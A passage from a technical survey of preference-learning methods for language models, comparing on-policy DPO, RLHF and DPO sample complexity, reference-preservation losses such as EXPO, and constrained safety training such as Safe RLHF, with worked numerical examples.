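Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this into a guarantee. In each round, the current policy generates pairs, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to them. A policy closer to the target also covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. Let $C$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $R$ of it. To bring the policy's parameters within ε of the target, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors, the total numbers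 of comparisons are

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with fixed data}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}\ \text{ with fresh data}.$$

With $C$ = 1,000, $R$ = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 million versus 250,000. The paper calls the separation exponential because the factor multiplying $C$ falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to a logarithm. But the total still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so at high accuracy the saving is a factor of about $C/R^2$. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, log-probabilities that are linear in known features up to a constant for each prompt, and a policy class that contains the target. The figure for fixed data is a lower bound for the worst starting policy.

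Kim and colleagues also explain why each round should keep the original reference policy in the loss. If the previous round's policy replaces it, each round adds the reward again. After $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, and as $K$ grows it approaches always giving the response with the highest reward. Fresh labels also can't correct the annotator, so if another model supplies them, the policy converges to that model's preferences.

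Shi and colleagues also list milder coverage conditions as an advantage of online DPO, but the starting policy still matters. The first batch needs on the order of $C$ comparisons, because the policy can't learn from good responses until it produces some. Kim and colleagues avoid this requirement by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution chosen to cover all the features. Two rounds are then enough. Computing that distribution requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is feasible for a small set of responses but not for free text.

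## Does direct optimisation need more data than a separate reward model?

DPO can need more comparisons than RLHF when the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it. If the two are equally complex and training is exact, both methods return the same policy from the same data. If the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences, DPO has an advantage that persists even with more data.

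### When both methods solve the same problem

For a fair comparison, RLHF and DPO should use the same preference data and have the same goal, which is to maximise the RLHF objective under the true reward. RLHF picks a reward from a set $\mathcal F$ of reward models and then looks for the best policy under it. DPO picks an implicit reward from the set $\mathcal R$ of rewards that its policies can express.

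If these two sets are identical, apart from constants for each prompt, RLHF's first stage minimises the same loss over the same set as DPO and finds the same reward. Its second stage returns the policy with this implicit reward, which is DPO's policy. This holds for any number of comparisons, noisy or not. Shi and colleagues credit the result to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which adds that a reward model can only lose information from the preferences, and that sampling from the policy creates none. Any advantage of RLHF must therefore come from a difference between the two sets, an extra penalty used in fitting, or imperfect training.

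### The first comparison of error rates

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived the first bounds for both methods side by side. They assume Bradley–Terry choices, a reward between 0 and 1 that is linear in $d_R$ features, and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to a constant for each prompt. Both classes contain their targets, and training finds the exact optimum. Leaving out logarithms and coverage factors, the shortfall in average reward after $n$ comparisons is of order

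$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

Each bound has a further term, which can be as large as β times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy with the highest reward, because the bounds measure reward alone while both methods also penalise leaving the reference policy. RLHF can shrink this term by setting β close to zero, but doing so in DPO would make the main term of its bound grow without limit. The best β for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives an error of the same order.

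With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, these formulas give about 0.03 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. DPO would need a million comparisons to match RLHF.

At a fixed β, DPO's bound shrinks faster than RLHF's as data accumulate, and Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to do better in large samples when $d_R=d_P$. This advantage is probably an artefact of the analysis. If both methods use the same features and no limit on the parameters binds, they return the same policy. As the derivation of π\* showed, any policy's shortfall in the RLHF objective is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The shortfall is roughly quadratic in the reward error, so it is of order $d/(\beta n)$ for both methods. RLHF's bound has a slower rate because it must also hold for β near zero.

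The bounds give no information when there are fewer comparisons than features, because $\sqrt{d/n}$ is then above 1 and a reward between 0 and 1 can't produce a shortfall that large. They therefore don't support Nika and colleagues' further claim that RLHF does better in this range, which is the usual one for language models.

The difference in dimension is avoidable in this setting too. A policy that multiplies the reference policy by an exponential of the reward features needs only $d_R$ parameters, and Shi and colleagues note that the two methods then need the same number of samples. The gap is harder to avoid when a policy generates its response one token at a time.

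### Which class contains the truth?

Shi and colleagues first assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so there is no sampling error and only the limits of the two classes matter. The results below are for pairs drawn from the reference policy.

| Reward models include the true reward | Policies include the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
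| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if the two sets of rewards are the same |

One example covers the two middle rows. Three responses have rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the reference policy makes them equally likely, and β = 1. Suppose first that the policy has a single parameter $x$ between −4 and 4 and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. This policy can make the zero-reward response less likely only by favouring one good response over the other.

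RLHF does this. At $x=4$ the bad response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.12 and the average reward rises from 8 to 10.6, with a KL penalty of only 0.66. DPO stays at $x=0$ because comparisons of response 1 with response 3 push $x$ up, comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down equally hard, and people are evenly split between 1 and 2. Fresh comparisons do not help, since Shi and colleagues prove that DPO still ends at the reference policy when the pairs are chosen by a sampler designed to imitate RLHF's updates, and the same calculation gives this result for pairs drawn directly from the current policy. AuxDPO, described earlier, addresses this kind of misfit with extra variables.

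If instead the policy is unrestricted but the reward model must score response 3 halfway between the other two, the best fit to the comparisons gives all three responses the same score. RLHF therefore stays at the reference policy, while DPO almost eliminates the bad response.

Shi and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its policy 175 billion. Nika and colleagues bound the effect of a limited reward model. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to ε, RLHF's bound contains an extra 2ε, which no amount of data removes, while lowering β as data accumulate can make DPO's extra term vanish. But a smaller β requires larger log-ratios to express the same reward, so the policy's parameters must grow. The theorem does not account for this growth, since it holds the parameters within a fixed limit.

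When both classes are too small, either RLHF or DPO can do better, as constructions by Shi and colleagues prove. In one, RLHF has only one reward available, which wrongly ranks a good response below the bad one. RLHF still scores 0.73 on the objective against DPO's 0.67, because following that reward happens to make the bad response rarer. In another, DPO beats RLHF by about 0.000005. These examples don't establish how large the difference usually is.

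If the two sets of rewards are the same, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO, which collects labels on new responses during training, can outperform both. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the one-parameter policy above, ordinary DPO reaches an average reward of 15.8 and online DPO reaches 21.0. However, only online DPO gets new labels in this comparison. An RLHF run that refitted its reward model to the same labels would learn the same reward function as online DPO.

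### A sparse reward becomes a dense policy

To isolate the effect of limited data, Shi and colleagues then assume that both classes contain their targets. They use the fact that a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first token before generating the rest.

Suppose a two-word response earns a reward of 1 if its second word is right and 0 otherwise, and β = 1. A reward model has to learn only which second word is right. The optimal policy must also favour first words that the reference policy tends to follow with the right second word. If the reference policy follows first word A with the right second word 80% of the time and first word B with it 10% of the time, the optimal policy roughly doubles the odds of A against B relative to the reference policy, because $(0.8e+0.2)/(0.1e+0.9)\approx 2.0$. The policy has to learn one such adjustment for every possible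 first word.

The formal version also has two tokens. The first token's own reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and the second token's weights are known. The construction makes the value of what may follow depend on all $d$ features of the first token. The reward model therefore has $k$ nonzero numbers to estimate and the policy has $d$. The mean squared errors in the reward gaps on the recorded pairs are of these orders:

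| Estimator | Error | With $d$ = 1,000, $k$ = 10, $n$ = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model limited to $k$ features | $k\log d/n$ | 0.000007 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.0026 |
| DPO, any estimator | at least $d/n$ | 0.0001 |

Searching for the best $k$ features, as in the first row, is generally intractable, so in practice the penalty in the second row replaces it. But the lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2\log d$, about 7 million here, and in that range the second row's upper bound is larger than DPO's lower bound. The separation from DPO is therefore proved only for the first row. The penalised estimator may also do better than DPO, since its true error can be below its upper bound, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

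The same caution applies to the quality of the final policy. Ignoring constants, the theorem shows an advantage for RLHF in this example only between about 7 and 14 million comparisons. A proof using the quadratic relation above would probably extend that range.

The lower bound also treats the dense part of the policy's target as unknown, although a learner could compute it from the features and the reference policy. The second token's features already supply this part to the reward model. If a DPO learner computed it and penalised departures from it instead of from zero, a lemma in the same paper would give DPO the same rate as the reward model. The comparisons therefore contain enough information for either method. RLHF benefits because the assumption that few features matter is easier to impose on a reward than on a policy.

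### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from a safety dataset and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They then trained on 10,000 prompts and evaluated on 2,000, with three random seeds.

They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and RLHF did better than DPO. They limited the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer, and DPO did better. With both limited, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. They used online DPO and trained it on the true reward's exact choice probabilities, so the tests isolate capacity but don't represent training on a fixed set of human labels.

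A separate test varied the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 9,000, with labels marking either the safer or the better response. On both kinds of label, a reward model trained from the same starting network outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. This agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm that sparsity is the reason. A reward model scores a response from the network's hidden state, while an implicit reward adds up token probabilities, and this difference may also affect how well each generalises.

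Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in larger studies. In tests on Llama and Tulu 2 models, RLHF beat DPO when RLHF had a good reward model. DPO beat RLHF in the original DPO paper, where the RLHF reward model started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs.

### Is judging simpler than producing?

Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations for the success of two-stage training and found most support for a *generation–verification gap*, where judging a response is simpler than producing one. Checking whether a poem rhymes only requires looking at the ends of its lines, but writing a rhyming poem requires planning each line around its last word. A simple judge is easy to learn from preferences. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. This set is much smaller than the set of all policies that fit the comparisons.

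The second stage can therefore help even though it adds no information. It uses computation to turn a simple rule into a complicated policy, whereas DPO has to learn that policy directly from the comparisons. The reverse-KL bound described earlier has a similar structure, because coverage multiplies only the complexity of the reward models.

Their tests included Pythia-1.4B. According to Shi and colleagues, labelling new responses did little to improve DPO in that setting, and a policy needed a larger network than a reward model did to avoid misfit. The first result counts against the idea that RLHF does better only because it trains on new responses. Shi and colleagues also present their sparse-reward theorem as a concrete example of the argument.

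There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, and such a network can represent very complicated rewards. The explanation then holds only if training favours simple rewards without anyone imposing them, which is plausible but harder to prove. A simple reward model can also be wrong. It may learn that people like long answers, and the second stage will then search for the policy that best exploits this error. Finally, the explanation predicts little benefit from a separate reward model where judging an answer is as hard as producing one, for example when the only way to check a short answer is to work it out again.

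### What ratings add to comparisons

Many datasets, such as UltraFeedback, include a score for each response as well as which one won. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two scores. Ratings help most when the reward gap is large, because the better response then wins almost every comparison, and the outcomes give little information about the gap's size. If a rating measures the gap with a standard deviation of 1, it provides as much Fisher information as about five comparisons when the true gap is 1, and about 150 when it is 5.

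They propose two main estimators. Let Δ be the winner's lead in implicit reward and $\hat g$ its lead in rating. The first, Ratings DPO, subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\hat g\Big).$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. The target becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta+\hat r/\beta_1}$, where $\hat r$ is the rating. The second estimator treats the rating gap as the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance $V$, and adds the two log-likelihoods:

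$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\frac{(\hat g-\Delta)^2}{2V}.$$

This version keeps the usual target and can use pairs that have no rating, for which it simply drops the second term.

Viano and colleagues prove that its shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\text{all}}\,\min\{e^{R_{\max}}R_{\max}^2,\;R_{\max}^2+V\}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The first term in the minimum applies to comparisons alone and the second to accurate ratings. With $R_{\max}=5$ and $V=1$ they are about 3,700 and 26, so the bound falls as if there were 140 times as much data. The coverage factor $C^{\text{all}}$ remains, because a rating gives no information about responses outside the data.

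The error of Ratings DPO depends on the smaller of two quantities, the squared error of the ratings and the error DPO would have without them. Bad ratings therefore need not make the result worse than DPO's if $\beta_1$ equals β times the ratio of the first quantity to the second, which developers rarely know. The theorem also measures success with a weaker penalty than DPO's. If the ratings are exactly right, the method counts the reward twice, and with $\beta=\beta_1=1$ it reaches the policy that RLHF would reach at β = 0.5. As the ratings approach perfection, the recommended $\beta_1$ approaches zero, and so does the penalty.

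In experiments with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, Ratings DPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of the six tests. The likelihood version had the highest win rate in two of the others but was less consistent. Part of the gain may come from the weaker penalty, since Viano and colleagues chose $\beta_1$ from five values but kept DPO's β at 0.1.

They also swapped the two scores in up to 30% of the training pairs. With $\beta_1=1/40$, performance fell quickly as the share of swapped scores rose. With $\beta_1=1/10$, it hardly changed. Adding random noise to the ratings gave similar results. The likelihood version still beat DPO when half the pairs had no rating.

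These results don't show that one stage is better than two, because the experiments did not include RLHF, which could fit a separate reward model to the same ratings using the same likelihood. The ratings in UltraFeedback also came from GPT-4, which in effect served as a reward model that somebody else had trained.

### Statistics, capacity or optimisation?

The advantage from a sparse or otherwise simple reward is statistical and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The failures in the three-response example come from limited capacity, so they persist even with unlimited data. Optimisation creates further differences, even when both classes contain the truth. In Nika and colleagues' upper bounds, each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining error by $1-1/n$ for the reward model and $1-\beta/n$ for DPO, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, DPO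 would need ten times as many steps for the same proportional reduction, although the bounds may overstate the delay. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO's updates can approximate RLHF's, with an error that can grow with the size of the rewards. When they multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF had a clear advantage at 4.

A developer could separate these causes by training a reward model and a DPO policy on increasing amounts of the same data and checking how well each predicts held-out choices. If the gap between them closes with more data, it is statistical, but if it levels off, that suggests a capacity limit. If both predict equally well but the RLHF policy is still better, the likely cause is the training or responses that the comparisons did not cover.

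## Can a training loss keep what the reference model already does well?

In theory, some losses can. Their exact optimum matches the reference policy on prompts where that policy is already ideal and improves on it for the others. DPO and the losses most closely related to it provably lack this property. The guarantee requires unlimited comparisons and a policy that can treat every prompt separately, and it depends on a definition of "ideal" that doesn't suit every prompt.

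### Preservation, and a family of losses that lack it

Hu and colleagues proposed two tests for a preference loss in 2024. A loss passes the *preservation* test if it leaves the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference is ideal and improves it elsewhere. It passes the *interpolation* test if its optimum moves from the ideal policy to the reference policy as β grows. In both tests, the ideal policy is Yun and colleagues' ideal model with γ = 1, whose odds match people's choices.

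The losses they study all have the form

$$\mathbb{E}\;\psi\Big(\mu\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big]-\mu\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big],\;\beta\Big).$$

Here μ is any increasing function, and ψ is *quasi-convex*, which means that it decreases and then increases, or does only one of these. DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO) both use the logarithm for μ. If $u$ is the difference inside ψ, DPO uses $\psi=-\log\sigma(\beta u)$ and IPO uses $\psi=(u-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. Versions of DPO that replace the KL penalty with another f-divergence keep DPO's ψ and use the derivative of $f$ as μ. Bregman Preference Optimization also belongs to the family, as does χ²-Preference Optimization apart from its clipping.

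In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues prove that if the optimum of such a loss comes closer to the ideal policy on the weak prompts, it must move away from the ideal policy on the strong ones. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a prompt has one pair of responses, and people prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$. The expected loss is $p\,\psi(u)+(1-p)\,\psi(-u)$, where $u$ now compares $y_1$ with $y_2$.
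2. The value of $u$ that minimises this depends on $p$, ψ and β, but not on the reference policy.
3. Keeping the reference policy means $u=0$. Improving a weak prompt therefore requires a minimum somewhere other than zero.
4. A strong prompt with the same $p$ has the same minimum, so the policy moves there too.

The theorem assumes that the prompts divide into strong and weak ones, that each prompt has a single pair of responses, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with no unanimous preferences, and that at least one strong and one weak prompt have the same $p$. The 2024 version left out the last condition, and without it the result is false. For example, if people are evenly split on every strong prompt, DPO does not change the model's behavior on those prompts, however much it changes it on the others.

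For DPO, an even split is the only exception. Take two prompts on which people prefer one response 73% of the time, so the ideal policy gives it with probability 0.73. The reference policy already does so on the strong prompt but gives each response half the time on the weak one. DPO's optimum gives the preferred response these probabilities:

| β | Strong prompt (reference 0.73) | Weak prompt (reference 0.50) |
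|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

At β = 1, DPO exactly corrects the policy on the prompt where the reference model does poorly, but overshoots on the prompt where it does well. It overshoots because the reference policy already reflects people's preference on that prompt, and DPO applies the same preference again.

Whether this counts as harm depends on the goal. The average reward on the strong prompt goes up because the policy gives the preferred response more often. DPO also preserves the order of the two responses, since it only strengthens a ranking that was already right. But the variety in the policy's responses no longer matches the variety in people's preferences, which matters mainly for questions of taste.

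The result also depends on what the labels mean. *Differential Information Distribution* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) shows that DPO's log-ratio is the uniquely optimal form of reward when the labels encode the difference between the reference policy and the target. On a prompt the reference model already handles well, there is no difference to encode, so such labels would split evenly and DPO would preserve the policy. But to produce these labels, annotators would have to judge how far each response improves on what the reference model tends to say, and they usually can't know what it tends to say.

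A loss can also fall outside the theorem by treating the reference policy differently from pair to pair. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the use of the reference conditional. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues make the related criticism that regularising towards a poor reference leads to poor results, and that recent remedies add settings developers must tune.

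### Strong and weak interpolation

A loss has *strong interpolation* if its optimum approaches the ideal policy as β falls to its lower limit, approaches the reference policy as β rises to its upper limit, and moves between the two for values in between. *Weak interpolation* is defined the same way, except that at the lower limit the optimum approaches a policy that always gives the ideal policy's most likely response.

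The difference is easy to see with three responses. Hu and colleagues use an ideal policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a reference policy of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. DPO's optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\pi_{\text{ideal}}^{1/\beta}$, which gives:

| β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

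As β falls, the policy comes close to the ideal at about β = 1, then concentrates its probability on a single response, which is the preference collapse described earlier.

Hu and colleagues prove that DPO has weak interpolation if no preference is unanimous, that IPO has it even when some are, and that no loss in the family has strong interpolation. At a given β, the preferences determine how far the optimum shifts a pair's odds from the reference odds. If the shift is finite, the optimum still depends on the reference policy, so it can't equal the ideal policy for every reference. If the shift is infinite, one response gets all the probability. The published proof takes μ to be the logarithm, but the same argument works for any increasing μ.

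The simulation used a policy with one free parameter per response, trained on these numbers. At β = 0.00001, policies trained with DPO, IPO and a version of DPO based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence all gave response 1 every time.

### With one label per pair, DPO's optimum ignores the reference

Weak interpolation assumes that the data show how often people prefer each response. Many datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the recorded preference is always 100%. DPO then drives the rejected response's probability towards zero for any value of β, as it does with any unanimous preference.

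Suppose the only record for the South Africa question is that C beat A. A policy that answers B 60% of the time and C 40% has zero loss because it never answers A, and so does a policy that answers B 99.9% of the time and C 0.1%. This holds whether β is 0.01 or 100, and for any reference policy that gives all three answers some probability. Hu and colleagues show that the f-divergence versions have the same defect. IPO avoids it because its targets are finite.

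*Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* shows that when no response appears in more than one pair, a policy with a separate parameter for each response minimises the DPO loss if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a nonzero probability. Nearly all of the probability can therefore go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change where training would eventually end.

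This can make the policy worse on prompts the reference model already handles well. On the strong prompt above, 27% of annotators would pick the less popular response. If one of them supplied the only label, an unrestricted policy trained to the optimum would give that response every time, even though the reference policy had the proportions exactly right.

Early stopping and similar limits keep trained models from reaching the optimum, so they don't behave this badly in practice (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*). Richer labels address the cause of the problem. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces each yes-or-no label with a graded one from a language model, and reports consistent gains on summarisation, dialogue and planning.

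### Explicit preference optimisation

The loss that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024 adds two separate terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is preference maximum likelihood with γ = 1, so with unlimited Bradley–Terry data only the ideal policy minimises it. The second term equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ up to a constant, and only the reference policy minimises it. In practice, minimising the second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference model's own answers.

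Preservation holds because the ideal and reference policies coincide on a strong prompt, so the same policy minimises both terms at every β. Strong interpolation also holds, because the first term dominates as β approaches zero and the second dominates as β grows.

The direction of the KL divergence determines which policy must be sampled. RLHF penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which requires samples from the policy as it changes. *Soft Preference Optimization* uses the same direction but reduces computation by generating a new batch of samples only once every several steps. Hu and colleagues need samples only from the reference policy, which they can generate before training begins. They used one sample per prompt, and the prompts for this term don't need preference labels.

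The second term also covers responses that nobody compared. In the earlier example with a fourth answer, D, two policies had the same DPO loss even though one of them gave D 90% of the time. The first term can't distinguish them either, but the divergence in the second term is 0.34 for the good policy and 2.5 for the bad one.

The 2025 paper calls the approach explicit preference optimisation (EXPO). It keeps this loss as the *compositional* version and adds a *regression* version, in which β runs from 0 to 1. Let $p_\theta$ be the policy's probability of giving the winner, counting only the two responses in the pair, and define $p_{\text{ref}}$ in the same way for the reference policy. The regression loss on a record is

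$$\big(p_\theta-[\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}+(1-\beta)]\big)^2.$$

The aim is to match the policy's choice probability to a weighted average of the reference policy's and people's. People's true probability $p$ is unknown, so the loss uses 1 for the recorded winner in its place. The expected squared error is still lowest at the intended average, $\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}+(1-\beta)\,p$, because $y_1$ wins a share $p$ of the records and the mean of the targets minimizes squared error. Hu and colleagues also prove both properties for this version. Unlike the compositional loss, this loss has no term for responses outside the recorded pairs.

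For the examples above, the compositional loss has these optima, assuming that people compare the three responses equally often in every pairing:

| β | Strong prompt | Weak prompt | Three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.47, 0.38, 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.57, 0.32, 0.11 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

With two responses, the optimum is $(p+\beta\,p_{\text{ref}})/(1+\beta)$. It lies between the reference policy and the ideal one, so training can't make the policy worse on any prompt by this measure. This guarantee is more useful than the theorem because it doesn't require the reference policy to be perfect on any prompt.

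### The simulation and the language-model tests

Hu and colleagues tested whether training preserves what the reference model already does well, using two prompts with three responses each. On the strong prompt, the ideal and reference policies both gave the responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On the weak prompt, the ideal probabilities were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. EXPO preserved the probabilities on the strong prompt at every β while improving those on the weak one. The other methods moved further from the ideal on the strong prompt as β fell.

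The choice of weak prompt happened to put the other methods at a disadvantage. People are evenly split between its first and third responses, so DPO trained on evenly balanced labels keeps their ratio at the reference policy's 3 to 1, when it should be 1 to 1. DPO can only lower the probability of the second response, which was already right. Its exact optimum is therefore further from the ideal than the reference policy is, at any β. The simulation confirms that EXPO does what the theorem guarantees, but it doesn't show the trade-off between weak and strong prompts, because DPO gains nothing on the weak prompt to offset its losses.

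The language-model tests used Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-4 compared the answers with the preferred responses in the dialogue data, and both versions of EXPO won more often than DPO and IPO. On the dialogue data, both EXPO versions also beat SimPO and KTO, which lie outside the family.

They then trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2:

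| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| EXPO, regression version | 14.6% | 20.3% |

The raw win rates of DPO and EXPO are equal, so the advantage comes entirely from the correction for length. In a separate test on the dialogue data with 25 answers per prompt, EXPO's answers were a little more varied than DPO's. Distinct word pairs made up 35% of all word pairs for EXPO's compositional version, 33% for its regression version and 29% for DPO. The theory predicts a difference in this direction because DPO concentrates probability on fewer responses.

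### Is the ideal policy worth preserving?

An ideal policy in this sense exists only if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences are cyclic, no policy matches all the pairs, so the theorem's "strong prompts" cannot exist.

Even when the ideal policy exists, it depends on the power γ. EXPO fixes γ at 1, but comparisons can't determine its value. A reference policy that is ideal under one power is generally not ideal under another, so training with the wrong γ will change the policy's responses to prompts where the reference was already ideal.

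EXPO can damage what the reference model does well. Suppose the reference model answers a factual question correctly 99% of the time, while only 90% of annotators recognise the right answer. The regression version of EXPO with β = 0.2, the value used in the AlpacaEval test, lowers the share of correct answers to about 92%. DPO at β = 1 raises it to 99.9%. EXPO protects the reference policy where it agrees with the annotators, so training can reduce accuracy on questions where the annotators are less reliable than the reference model.

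### From separate prompts to a trained network

Real reference models are unlikely to be ideal on any large set of prompts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-odds between the two responses in a pair had a standard deviation of about 47, as noted earlier. Preferences between 10% and 90% correspond to log-odds between −2.2 and 2.2. If the model's log-odds were normally distributed around zero, fewer than one pair in 25 would fall in that range, and even those might not match people's choices. Dividing by length would reduce the mismatch, but the theorem's guarantee would then apply to a different policy.

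The guarantee also weakens when each pair has only one label. At β = 0.2, a single vote for the popular response on the strong prompt moves the regression version's optimum from 0.73 to 0.95, and a single vote for the other response moves it to 0.15. These values still reflect the reference policy, unlike DPO's optima of 1 and 0, and their average over annotators is the correct 0.73. But preserving what the reference model does well on each prompt requires either many judgments of the same pair or a network that pools evidence from similar prompts.

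The proof of preservation minimises the loss on each prompt separately, but a network that pools evidence shares parameters across prompts. Suppose the policy has only one parameter, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of the preferred response on both the strong and the weak prompt. As β approaches zero, the probability of that response at EXPO's optimum approaches 0.64 on the weak prompt and 0.83 on the strong one, but it should have stayed at 0.73 on the strong prompt.

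Hu and colleagues argue that limits on training pose no problem for EXPO because they didn't derive it from RLHF. This is a fair defence of the derivation, which doesn't rely on an unrestricted policy, but the preservation theorem still fails in the example just given.

The compositional loss offers a practical safeguard because its second term resists changes on any prompt for which the developer has sampled reference answers. A developer who knew which prompts the reference model handles well could sample more answers to them. Hu and colleagues did not try this. Their language-model tests measured overall win rates and variety, not whether answers to those prompts stayed good.

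## Can safety limits be guaranteed without a reward or cost model?

In theory, some direct methods can guarantee safety limits using only comparisons and safety labels, because the policy that exactly optimizes their objective provably gives unsafe responses rarely or never. But training seldom reaches that exact optimum, so guaranteeing a limit for the trained policy requires testing its own responses. The test is only as reliable as the safety judgments it uses.

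### A limit on average harm, or a ban

Give each response a cost $c(x,y)$ as well as a reward, with a positive cost for harmful responses. The developer wants the best value of the RLHF objective, subject to one of two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)]\le 0\quad\text{(average limit)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad c(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for every response π can give (ban)}.$$

Suppose a policy's responses have a cost of −1 on nine prompts out of ten and a cost of 5 on the tenth. The average is −0.4, so the policy meets the first condition even though a tenth of its responses are harmful. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in which a model looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in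 a few categories of harm. They give each category its own safety margin.

A *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 turns the limit on average cost into a penalty for harm. The policy then maximises the average of $r-\lambda c$ minus the KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with an unsafe response with probability 0.3 and a safe one otherwise. The unsafe response is more helpful, with a reward higher by 1, and β = 1. Ordinary preference training would raise its probability to 54%. Suppose also that the unsafe response has a cost of 1, the safe one has a cost of 0, and the limit on the average is 1%. Each unit of λ divides the odds of the unsafe response by $e$, so λ ≈ 4.75 meets the limit exactly. A lower λ breaks the limit, and a higher λ reduces helpfulness unnecessarily. Developers don't know the right value in advance, so *primal-dual* algorithms alternate between improving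 the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if the average cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below.

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) works this way. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and their judgments are used to train separate reward and cost models. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy while λ is adjusted. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) moved the constraint into DPO, but its method still needed reward and cost models to relabel the pairs.

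### SafeDPO: a ban written into the labels

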